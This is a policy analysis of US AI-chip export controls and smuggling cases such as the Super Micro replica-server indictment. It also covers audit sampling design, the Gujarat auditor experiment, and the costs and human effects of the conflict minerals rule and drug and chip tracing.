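The confusion began in January 2025, when the Biden administration moved the requirement into a much broader rule that required licences worldwide. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the broader rule's new requirements. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement had applied all along.

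Sellers who had assumed otherwise may have supplied Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime, but the guidance includes no estimate of how many chips they sold. It allows genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they have until further notice, so it mostly affects new purchases.

The guidance covers only places outside the United States. A Chinese-owned company based in the United States can buy chips there without an export licence because nothing has been exported. ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which summarises a CBS News investigation, reports that some of these companies have leased or sold their chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The export rules apply again at that point, but the Chinese-owned company is now the seller and would have to vet its own customers.

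Chinese companies can also try to buy chips openly, and US policy on these sales has changed several times. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. Over the next three months, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

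In December 2025, the US government decided to allow sales of the faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now judge each licence application individually, instead of presuming they will refuse it, if the chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, are too fast to qualify.

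The exporter has to show that its sales won't delay orders from US customers. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number US customers have received, so if US customers have received 600,000, China can get at most 300,000. The exporter also has to name any remote users from China and seven other countries or territories. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must verify that the company won't give undisclosed users model weights trained on the chips.

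An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. The test confirms that the chips are no faster than the licence allows, but it can't show who uses them afterwards. To establish who the users are, the government relies mostly on the exporter's certifications, which it says it will routinely check by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

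Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China gets an individual review, but it still faces a presumption of refusal if it wants them for one in Malaysia. This is odd, because the United States could arguably monitor or cut off remote use of chips in Malaysia more easily than use of chips in China.

Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026. In computing capacity, that is about 8% of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

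### Nvidia's position

Smuggled chips may provide a third of China's AI computing power, though Epoch AI puts their share of the world's total at about 3%. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. The company later called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That phrase fits the global share but understates how much smuggling matters to China.

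The Megaspeed case made this position harder to defend. In late November, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang). Chips that fast don't qualify for the new licensing policy, so these probably didn't arrive legally.

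In a written statement to House committees on 1 December, Huang said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips. Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that proof of diversion would contradict the first statement but not necessarily the second.

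At the Senate hearing, Huang conceded, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly broken the rules and had found no proof against Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

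In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that no company can stop smuggling alone. He announces a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and mentions software Nvidia has developed to detect smuggling.

Huang's defence depends on what Nvidia believed about its customers, so what the government had told the company matters. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. If the letters contained specific warnings about a buyer, Nvidia would find it harder to argue that it had no reason for suspicion.

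### Did the controls still limit China's computing power?

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that China had obtained about 1.2 million of them through legal imports and domestic production. Adding smuggled chips brings China's share of the world total to between 7% and 13%, from the low to the high end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

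Counting rented chips raises China's share somewhat. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents that includes Chinese use of Western cloud services, which would be about 12% of Epoch AI's world total. The newsletter got a similar number, 2.8 million, by adding up the chips that China's AI companies need for their work. Its author admits that the second method involved much more guessing and that both figures could be wrong.

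It's uncertain whether the controls caused a small share, since nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. Prices are some evidence that the controls did. Smuggled chips have sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers probably wouldn't pay if they could get enough legally. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that some kinds of chip weren't scarce. Since mid-2025, Beijing has also caused some of the shortage itself by restricting the H20.

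Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of that share is rented lawfully, so better policing of smugglers wouldn't affect it.

How much leakage is tolerable depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to keep one country's total computing power below another's, a control can miss hundreds of thousands of chips and still be useful. Finding every large training run is much harder. One smuggler reportedly handled a single order of 2,400 H100s. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so those chips could match the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4 in

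2 × 10^25 / (2,400 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or about eight months. GPT-4 is far behind today's best models, but a regulator who wanted to rule out undeclared runs of even that size would have to find nearly every diversion as large as this one. It accounts for less than half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

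## Why did inspections and audits miss diverted goods?

Most of the checks relied on labels and documents, and smugglers can fake both. The company under inspection often paid the auditor or had time to prepare for the visit. An experiment in India found that auditors report much more honestly when someone else chooses and pays them. But even an honest auditor can mistake a convincing replica for the genuine product.

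### The Super Micro warehouse

The most detailed account of a staged inspection comes from the charges over servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York indicted Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in the firm's name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Gerut's *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped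 servers to China* (2026) reports that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers.

How many servers reached China is unclear. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, but the same release mentions "thousands" of dummy servers. The man from Atlanta who ordered 750 servers for a Thai firm agreed to pay about $227,000 each. At that price, the $510 million in servers allegedly diverted in April and May 2025 would amount to about 2,250 machines. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the number could be well below that.

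As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to forge leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space. A defence lawyer told Gerut that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. If the indictment is right, that is a little unfair to the staff, who noticed a problem but had a board member working against them.

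In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The real servers had allegedly left for China, and the defendants had put non-working replicas in their place. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again. Surveillance cameras filmed them loosening labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas and their boxes.

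The August audit probably missed the replicas, since the defendants were unlikely to reuse them if the auditors had noticed. It's less clear that the December inspection failed. Prosecutors haven't said whether the Commerce officer believed the display, and they filed charges only three months later, so the government may already have known a good deal at the time of the inspection.

Both visits also came late. By August, the $510 million worth of servers had been gone for about three months, though a perfect audit then could still have stopped later sales.

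### What Sun admitted

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. The plea establishes a conspiracy to send servers to China illegally. The public details about the replicas and Sun's false statements to the Commerce officer still come from the indictment.

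Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027, and neither side has disclosed whether he agreed to cooperate (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court. No jury has yet heard the evidence about who inside the company knew.

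### Two reviews by the board

Super Micro's board had already investigated the company's exports while the alleged scheme was under way. In 2024, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) resigned during its audit of the company, writing that it could no longer rely on management. The board appointed a new director to investigate, and she hired a law firm and forensic accountants, who reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted. The director reported finding no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls or knew that products might be diverted, and she judged the compliance programme reasonable.

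Eleven transactions is a small sample. If 5% of a company's exports were diverted, a random sample of 11 would include at least one of them only 43% of the time. EY had singled out these 11 rather than picking them at random, so the chance could have been higher or lower. If none of them were sales to Company-1, even a perfect review would have missed the scheme. If some were, the paperwork would have named Company-1 as the user.

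Two independent directors led a second investigation, which ended in August 2026. They again used outside lawyers and accountants, and examined the sales in the indictment and a selection of other customers. They found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the smuggling or that the company had sold restricted products to banned buyers, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. But the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

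Sun's guilty plea two months later doesn't contradict the second finding. Super Micro sold the servers to Company-1, which nobody has described as a banned buyer, and the illegal conduct came after that sale. An investigation can therefore clear every sale and still provide little evidence of where the goods are. Super Micro published few details, so outsiders can't tell how the directors chose the other customers or whether anyone inspected the servers in person.

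### How many servers would an inspector need to test?

An inspector can't test everything in a large warehouse, but a fairly small random sample is enough if the test is good. Let f be the share of items that are fake, d the chance that the test exposes a fake, and n the number of items tested. The chance of finding at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f·d)^n.

Suppose that 5% of the items are fake and the inspector tests 60.

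| Chance that a test exposes a fake | Chance of finding at least one in 60 | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 20% | 45% | 299 |
| 0% (reads labels only) | 0% | No number is enough |

The bottom row is closest to the Super Micro allegations. If someone has moved a genuine serial number onto a replica, an inspector who compares stickers with a packing list will find that they match, no matter how many he checks.

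The 20% row is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each fake gives the inspector a separate chance to spot a problem. Replicas from the same workshop look alike. Suppose one inspector in five can recognise this kind of replica and the other four never can. The chance of finding a fake in a sample of 60 items is then 19%, and a larger sample could not raise it above 20%.

The replicas didn't work, so an inspector could easily have run a better test by picking a server, plugging it in and checking that it ran. A warehouse may not have enough power to run many AI servers at once, but the inspector could test them one at a time. Because replicas had allegedly replaced all the servers, testing one or two would very likely have been enough.

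The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks the sample. A smuggler with 2,000 servers could send 1,940 to China and keep 60. If he chooses which servers the inspector sees, they will all pass, even though the tests are reliable.

An inspector who samples only what is on the shelves can't discover that something is missing, so it is safer to draw the sample from the manufacturer's sales records. For a while, Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. If someone had picked ten of the imported chips at random from the sales records, there would have been a 99% chance that Nvidia couldn't locate at least one. That would have been a good reason to keep looking, though not proof of smuggling. Nvidia later said it had found nearly all of the chips.

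Advance notice weakens all of these checks. If the inspector sends the list of serial numbers a week ahead, the host can put matching labels on replica servers. Replicas would still fail a test that requires the servers to run, so a smuggler would have to bring in real ones. Announcing the list on arrival leaves little time to do that.

### What changed when auditors stopped working for the polluter

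The discussion so far has assumed honest inspectors. The best evidence on dishonest inspectors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

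The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team re-measured a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest measurement wouldn't produce.

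The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the problem was mostly their incentives rather than a lack of skill. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, averaged across pollutants, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

Re-measuring a fifth of the readings was enough to worry an auditor, because one who invents ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that the second team will check at least one of them. But the experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central fund or the second visits.

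The same conflict of interest exists in the other supply chains. Super Micro was auditing one of its own best customers, and ITSCI, the mineral tagging scheme, collects a levy on every tonne it tags. Gujarat's rules would have kept out auditors like Chang's allegedly "friendly" one, because they wouldn't have let Chang choose his auditor.

However, the Gujarat reform addressed auditors who knew the truth and didn't report it. A factory can't easily replace its chimney with a dummy, so anyone who took an honest reading got roughly the right answer. With AI servers, a randomly assigned auditor on a fixed fee could still read a false label and believe it, and so could the second team.

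### Nobody checked the mineral auditors

The US conflict minerals rule also involves private audits, but very few companies have had them. SEC staff said in April 2014 that a company needed an audit only if it chose to describe its products as "DRC conflict free". Ten companies filed audits in 2014 and 2015, according to GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), while 1,321 companies filed disclosures in 2014 alone. These audits cover whether a company designed its due diligence properly and carried it out as described, but they don't establish where the minerals came from.

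Congress had told the Commerce Department to assess how accurate the audits were and to report by January 2013. By July 2016, Commerce had assessed none. Its officials told GAO that they lacked the knowledge and skills. Commerce later reviewed the 19 audits that companies filed in 2016 and planned to review the 16 from 2017, but declined to recommend better auditing practices while the SEC was reconsidering its rule. In 2021, it admitted that it had not assessed any audits filed from 2018 to 2020 and couldn't confirm how many there were. As of February 2026, it had taken no further action.

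Auditors in this system therefore ran little risk that anyone would check their work, roughly the opposite of what the researchers set up in Gujarat. There is no evidence that the mineral auditors lied as the Gujarat auditors did, but nobody was able to find out whether they had.

Audits at smelters cover far more metal, but GAO found that smelters generally rely on documents to establish where ore came from, and that these documents may be fraudulent. Ore can also pass through several stages of processing, and each stage is another opportunity for fraud. An auditor who reads only the smelter's files can't detect a false origin that someone entered at the mine.

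### Too few inspectors

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is also responsible for inspecting exported chips. CNAS noted that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, which many known smuggling routes pass through. Company-1 allegedly spent about 45 times as much on servers as the government's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

These numbers are less hopeless than they look against hundreds of thousands of exported chips, because the work of inspection depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. An inspector needs to sample about 60 servers whether a warehouse holds 2,000 or 20,000. If it takes 15 minutes to unpack a server and switch it on, 60 will take 15 hours, or about two working days. With travel and paperwork, one officer might manage 50 such visits a year.

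Fifty visits could reach every site if all the chips were in 50 large data centres, but only a fraction of the sites if smugglers spread their purchases over hundreds of small firms, as in one of the two routes that CNAS modelled.

The number of diversions an officer finds also depends on whether he knows where to look. Suppose a region has 1,000 sites, goods are being diverted at 20 of them, and a visit to any of those 20 always exposes the diversion. An officer who visits 50 sites a year at random will find one diversion a year on average. If he instead follows up 50 tips about different sites, and one tip in four is right, he will find 12 or 13.

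### Paying people to report smugglers

In May 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which is meant to produce more such tips. Informants whose original information to the Bureau of Industry and Security leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also provide confidentiality and protection against retaliation. The House had not yet passed it when the senators announced the vote.

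Whistleblower rewards suit large-scale smuggling because it takes many people. The Super Micro scheme allegedly involved executives at Company-1, several brokers, a logistics company and whoever made the thousands of replicas. Any of them could have told an inspector to test the servers by plugging one in. A $100 million fine would bring a reward of $10 million to $30 million, probably far more than a warehouse worker could earn by keeping quiet.

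The weakness is that the reward depends on the government collecting a fine. A front company may have no money left by the time it is caught, and one abroad may refuse to pay. Informants would then get little or nothing, however good their information was. They therefore have the strongest incentive to report large US manufacturers or distributors, which have assets the government can reach.

The bill doesn't appropriate new money either. Fines would pay for the rewards and running the programme, but the first tips would arrive before the first fines. If many tips came in, the 60-day deadline could force the bureau to open many investigations with its existing staff, and each might get less attention.

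### Which features of an audit mattered

The most important feature of an AI server inspection is whether the inspector tests the server itself. In the formula above, if the test can never expose a fake, the chance of success is zero, however large the sample or independent the inspector. The Commerce Department didn't depend on Company-1 for money, but the defendants allegedly still expected their replicas to pass its inspection.

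The evidence is strongest for the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor, because Gujarat is the only case here with a randomised comparison. This factor matters most when a good test exists but the auditor would rather not report the result. The evidence on who picks the sample and how much notice the host gets is weaker, consisting mainly of arithmetic and the allegations against Liaw, Chang and Sun, which a jury will start to consider in March.

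All four features would be fairly cheap to improve for chips. The government could assign the inspectors, who would arrive with little warning, pick serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales records and ask to see those servers running. They would also need to read the serial number from the chip's electronics, since a smuggler could put the right sticker on another working server. Timing is a harder problem. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly left within a few weeks, so yearly visits would usually come too late to stop a shipment like that. This is one reason for the interest in checking a chip's location remotely.

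## What did compliance cost, and who paid?

US companies spent roughly $700 million on their first conflict minerals reports, about a fifth of what the SEC had forecast, and they have probably spent much less each year since. The rule did the most harm to Congolese mining communities, which it didn't regulate. Miners lost their buyers, and infant deaths near the affected mines appear to have more than doubled.

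### Forecasts for the conflict minerals rule

The SEC first estimated that complying with its draft rule would cost $71.2 million. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), whose members would have to comply, put the initial cost at $9.4 billion to $16 billion. Researchers at Tulane University estimated $7.93 billion. They thought the SEC had ignored much of the supply chain and NAM had counted too many suppliers.

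In its August 2012 final rule, the SEC forecast that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013).

Schwartz and Nelson (2019), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, call the SEC's forecast of $3 billion to $4 billion baseless. They explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) that the SEC did no research of its own. It changed some inputs in Tulane's model to get the lower figure and some in NAM's to get the higher one. NAM assumed that the average company would spend $1 million on computer systems, while Tulane assumed $205,000 for small companies. The SEC chose a number in between, $410,000, for large companies without giving evidence. One survey behind Tulane's model got 60 responses from 3,839 companies.

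### What companies reported spending

Tulane surveyed companies again in June 2014, when the first reports were due. It estimated that about 1,300 companies had spent $709.7 million, an average of $545,962 each, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*. Staff time made up $421 million, outside help $150 million, and computer systems $138 million. Audits cost only $650,000, because hardly any company needed one.

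Only 112 companies answered, so the total is a rough extrapolation. The largest computing expense comes to exactly $75,000 per company, which looks more like an assumed average than a measured one.

The SEC's forecast was much closer per company than in total. The SEC expected 5,994 filings, so its forecast of $3 billion to $4 billion works out to $500,000 to $670,000 per filing. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast included some suppliers' costs, while the survey covered only the companies that filed. But much of the error seems to have come from overestimating how many companies would file. One reason fewer filed is that the SEC later said informally that the rule didn't cover chemical compounds of the four metals, which removed many products and companies from its scope, according to National Law Review.

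Estimates of the yearly cost since then vary widely. Claigan, a compliance consultancy, put the average at under $20,000 per company for 2016, down from $35,000 for 2014, according to CNW's *Conflict Minerals Compliance Costs Drop by 45%* (2017). Claigan Environmental's *Average cost to issuers has dropped over past three years* explains that the estimate excludes answering customers' questions and the time of any employee who spends less than a fifth of the week on conflict minerals. The excluded work could be most of the total at a manufacturer with 1,000 suppliers.

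The SEC's *Form SD Supporting Statement* (2024) assumes about 481 hours per company, a quarter of them by outside professionals at $600 an hour. These outside fees come to $72.7 million a year for 1,009 companies. Staff time adds another $25 million at about $70 an hour, the rate implied by the 2014 survey's $421 million for six million staff hours.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Per company |
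|---|---|---|---|
| SEC forecast, 2012 | Initial cost | $3–4 billion | $500,000–670,000 |
| Tulane survey, 2014 | First reports | $710 million | $546,000 |
| Claigan, 2016 reporting period | Core tasks only | $23 million a year | Under $20,000 |
| SEC, 2024 | Outside professionals | $73 million a year | $72,000 |
| SEC hours, with staff at $70 an hour | Outside professionals and staff | $98 million a year | $97,000 |

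The last row is probably the best guide to current costs, but it's still weak evidence, because the SEC says its figures for hours don't come from a representative survey.

### The case for repeal in 2026

In early April 2026, NAM asked the State Department to help end the rule, according to Supply Chain Connect's *New Call to Reverse the Conflict Minerals Disclosure Mandate*. NAM called the costs "staggering" and repeated its 2011 forecast of $9.4 billion to $16 billion. Its only example of actual spending was a large member that reported $2 million a year in 2017, with up to 4.5 full-time employees on the work. The $2 million is about 20 times the average in the last row of the table. It may well be accurate for a very large manufacturer, but it is little evidence of what the other thousand companies spend.

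The chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump in June, asking him to end, revise or waive the requirements. They said companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. Those are Tulane's figures for the first round of reports, so the letter understates the total since 2014.

NAM also says the rule has cost companies "billions of dollars". If the first round cost $710 million and each of the next 11 cost $98 million, the total by early 2026 was about $1.8 billion. Suppliers' costs would add to this, so "billions" is plausible, but the first-round cost would still be far below $9.4 billion.

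The stronger argument for repeal is that the reports contain little information. About 90% of the companies that filed full conflict minerals reports in 2015 couldn't say whether their products were conflict free, according to Posner (2015). GAO found that most companies that did due diligence in 2023 still couldn't tell whether their minerals came from the region.

The Enough Project, an advocacy group that supports the rule, says that more than three quarters of the world's smelters and refiners for the four metals have passed third-party audits, and that no system for certifying mines existed before the law. The audits could continue if the rule were repealed, since the EU also relies on them, but US companies would have less reason to insist on them.

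### Infant deaths near the mines

Manufacturers could stop buying from Congo at little cost to themselves, but miners couldn't easily find other buyers. Before the law, an estimated 785,000 people worked in small-scale mining in Congo's eastern provinces. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" minerals market rather than a "conflict-free" one.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, studied infant deaths among children born from 2007 to 2012, using a 2013–14 household survey in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths. They counted a village as affected if it was in the area covered by the US conflict map or Kabila's mining ban, and within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine that had operated before the law.

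Mortality could have changed in these villages for other reasons, such as a bad malaria season or a change in metal prices. The researchers therefore used a triple difference:

effect = (change near mines − change far from mines, inside the zone) − (change near mines − change far from mines, outside the zone).

The first bracket removes anything that affected the whole zone equally. The second removes anything, including metal prices, that affected villages near such mines everywhere.

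The study found that the policy raised infant mortality by 86 deaths per 1,000 births, from a baseline of 60 to 146, and describes this 143% increase as conservative. Mothers in affected villages also acquired fewer health goods such as mosquito nets, which suggests that lost income was part of the cause. Near similar mines outside the zone, infant mortality fell as metal prices rose. Part of the estimated increase may therefore be an improvement that the affected villages missed, so the actual rate there was not necessarily 146.

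Several checks support the result. Mortality had followed similar trends in the affected and comparison villages before July 2010. The effect did not appear near gold mines, where trade continued. It was similar with a distance threshold of 10 or 30 kilometres and faded at 40 and 50, as it should if the mines were the reason.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. The survey shifted each village's location by up to 10 kilometres to protect privacy, and it recorded where mothers lived in 2013–14, not where they had given birth. The estimate also combines the boycott with the mining ban, so it doesn't measure the effect of filing reports. But the effect is large, and it's hard to see how these problems could have produced it only near the boycotted mines.

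Mortality also rose near mines that armed groups had not controlled, so the boycott harmed communities that weren't financing those groups. Parker and colleagues calculated that the policy would have had to prevent 116 violent events near a village during an infant's first year to offset the extra deaths. Only 0.4% of the infants in their sample lived near enough fighting for that to be possible.

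### Did tagging raise miners' incomes?

Miners whose ore entered a tagging scheme earned more at first. A US official said in 2013 that miners in a South Kivu scheme earned $4 a kilogram for tin ore, compared with $2 for uncertified ore, according to Engineering News' *Tin miners getting twice the price for certified DRC ore*. Most large buyers were refusing untagged ore at the time, so the gap may reflect a fall in the price of untagged ore rather than a premium for tagging.

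A later comparison found no such gap. PRG, IPIS, SFR and Ulula's *Evaluating Due Diligence Programs for Conflict Minerals* (2020) surveyed 104 mines and 1,054 households in South Kivu and Maniema at the end of 2019, matching areas in the ITSCI tagging scheme with similar areas outside it. It found no sign that the traced mines got higher prices or produced more. Households near them reported consuming more, but that evidence was weak. They also reported 27% less presence and taxation by the army, which often extorts miners.

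A company that takes part in the tagging programmes paid for the study, though the researchers say they designed and interpreted it independently. Matching left only 43 cases in the main sample, so the study could have missed a modest difference in price.

Miners have little money to cover extra costs. IPIS, a Belgian research institute, and the consultancy Levin Sources found that miners' families in eastern Congo struggle to cover basic needs, even though mining is among the best-paid work available. They recommend that manufacturers keep buying. A publication from Germany's development ministry, BMZ, warns that firms near the mine bear a disproportionate share of the cost of tracing, while those further down the chain often get the benefits.

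### What small pharmacies pay

In its current assessment of small pharmacies, the FDA has to determine whether they can get the software and hardware for electronic tracing, whether the cost is prohibitive, and whether the systems fit into their work. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* notes that the cost includes installation and maintenance as well as the purchase price.

The FDA asked small pharmacies to complete a voluntary survey by 22 September 2026. It has up to 41 questions, including some on the staff time and money pharmacies have spent, according to Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*. The FDA expected 922 responses, each taking about two hours (PolicyRisk's *FDA Asks Small Dispensers to Report Drug Tracking Info*, 2025). The results could lead to waivers or easier ways to comply, so pharmacies with high costs have more reason to respond.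 Consultants, some of whom sell compliance services, can also answer for a pharmacy.

The FDA plans to publish the assessment for comment and hold a public meeting before the small pharmacies' exemption ends in November 2027. By then, larger pharmacies will have paid for full tracing for two years.

### What chip tracking might cost

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use security mechanisms such as site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million through 2031.

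This is a poor guide to what companies would pay. Exporters already need a licence for these chips, so CBO doesn't count extra licence conditions as a new mandate. The only private cost it assessed was what companies that don't need a licence would spend answering the government's questions. It expects that cost to stay under $214 million a year, the legal threshold for such mandates. Neither figure includes the cost of putting a tracker in every exported chip.

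The conflict minerals rule cost companies far more than it cost the SEC. By 2015, the SEC had spent $2.75 million on the rule, according to Mining Weekly's *US SEC spent $2.75m on conflict mineral rules, White says*. Companies spent about 260 times as much on their first reports alone.

Supporters of the chip bill expect it to be cheap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that low-cost ways to locate a chip already exist, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a software update could be enough. Opponents have focused on security risks, as in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require an analysis of the costs. Bill Huizenga, who introduced the House bill, also co-signed the June letter against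 the minerals rule.

### Tracing cost as a share of the price

Engineering News' *Congolese mining company leaves ITSCI certification scheme over cost* reports that tagging in Rwanda cost $130 to $180 per tonne in 2019, according to the chair of the country's mining association. That is 13 to 18 cents per kilogram, or 3% to 5% of the $4 a kilogram that miners got for tagged tin ore in 2013.

Tagging takes a much smaller share of the price at export. A Congolese mine sold its tin for an average of $33,877 per tonne in one quarter of 2025, according to the International Tin Association (2025). If export-grade ore is 60% tin, a kilogram of ore is worth about $20 (0.6 × $33.88), ignoring smelting charges, and tagging costs less than 1% of that. Exporters pay the levy, but they can pass some of it on by offering miners less.

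For medicine, sorting out bad records might cost about 30 cents per package. At the error rates the industry reported in 2025, about 3% of packages would reach a pharmacy with a fault in their record. If each fault took ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, it would cost $10 to fix, or 30 cents when spread over all packages. Gilead valued the 85,247 bottles in its lawsuit at about $250 million, or $2,930 each, so 30 cents is about 0.01% of a bottle's value. For a $10 bottle of a generic drug, it would be 3%. Scanners, software and printing would cost extra.

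For chips, inspections are the simplest method to price. An officer who costs $240,000 a year and makes 50 visits costs $4,800 per visit, before travel. The inspection cost per chip depends on how many chips are at the site. The servers ordered for a Thai firm in 2023 cost about $227,000 each. If each held eight chips, as is common, the price was about $28,400 per chip, including its share of the server.

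| Traced unit | Tracing cost | Price | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of tin ore, sold by a miner | $0.13–0.18 | $4 | 3–5% |
| 1 kg of tin ore, at export | $0.13–0.18 | about $20 | 0.6–0.9% |
| Bottle of HIV medicine | $0.30 (faulty records only) | $2,930 | 0.01% |
| Bottle of a cheap generic | $0.30 (faulty records only) | $10 | 3% |
| AI chip, one of 2,000 at a site | $2.40 per visit | $28,400 | 0.01% |
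| AI chip, one of 40 at a site | $120 per visit | $28,400 | 0.4% |

These figures come from different years and include several assumptions, so only the large differences mean much. Even four visits a year to the small site would cost less than 2% of the chips' price, so AI chips can justify checks that would be far too expensive for a bag of ore.

### Delay, lost sales and fixed costs

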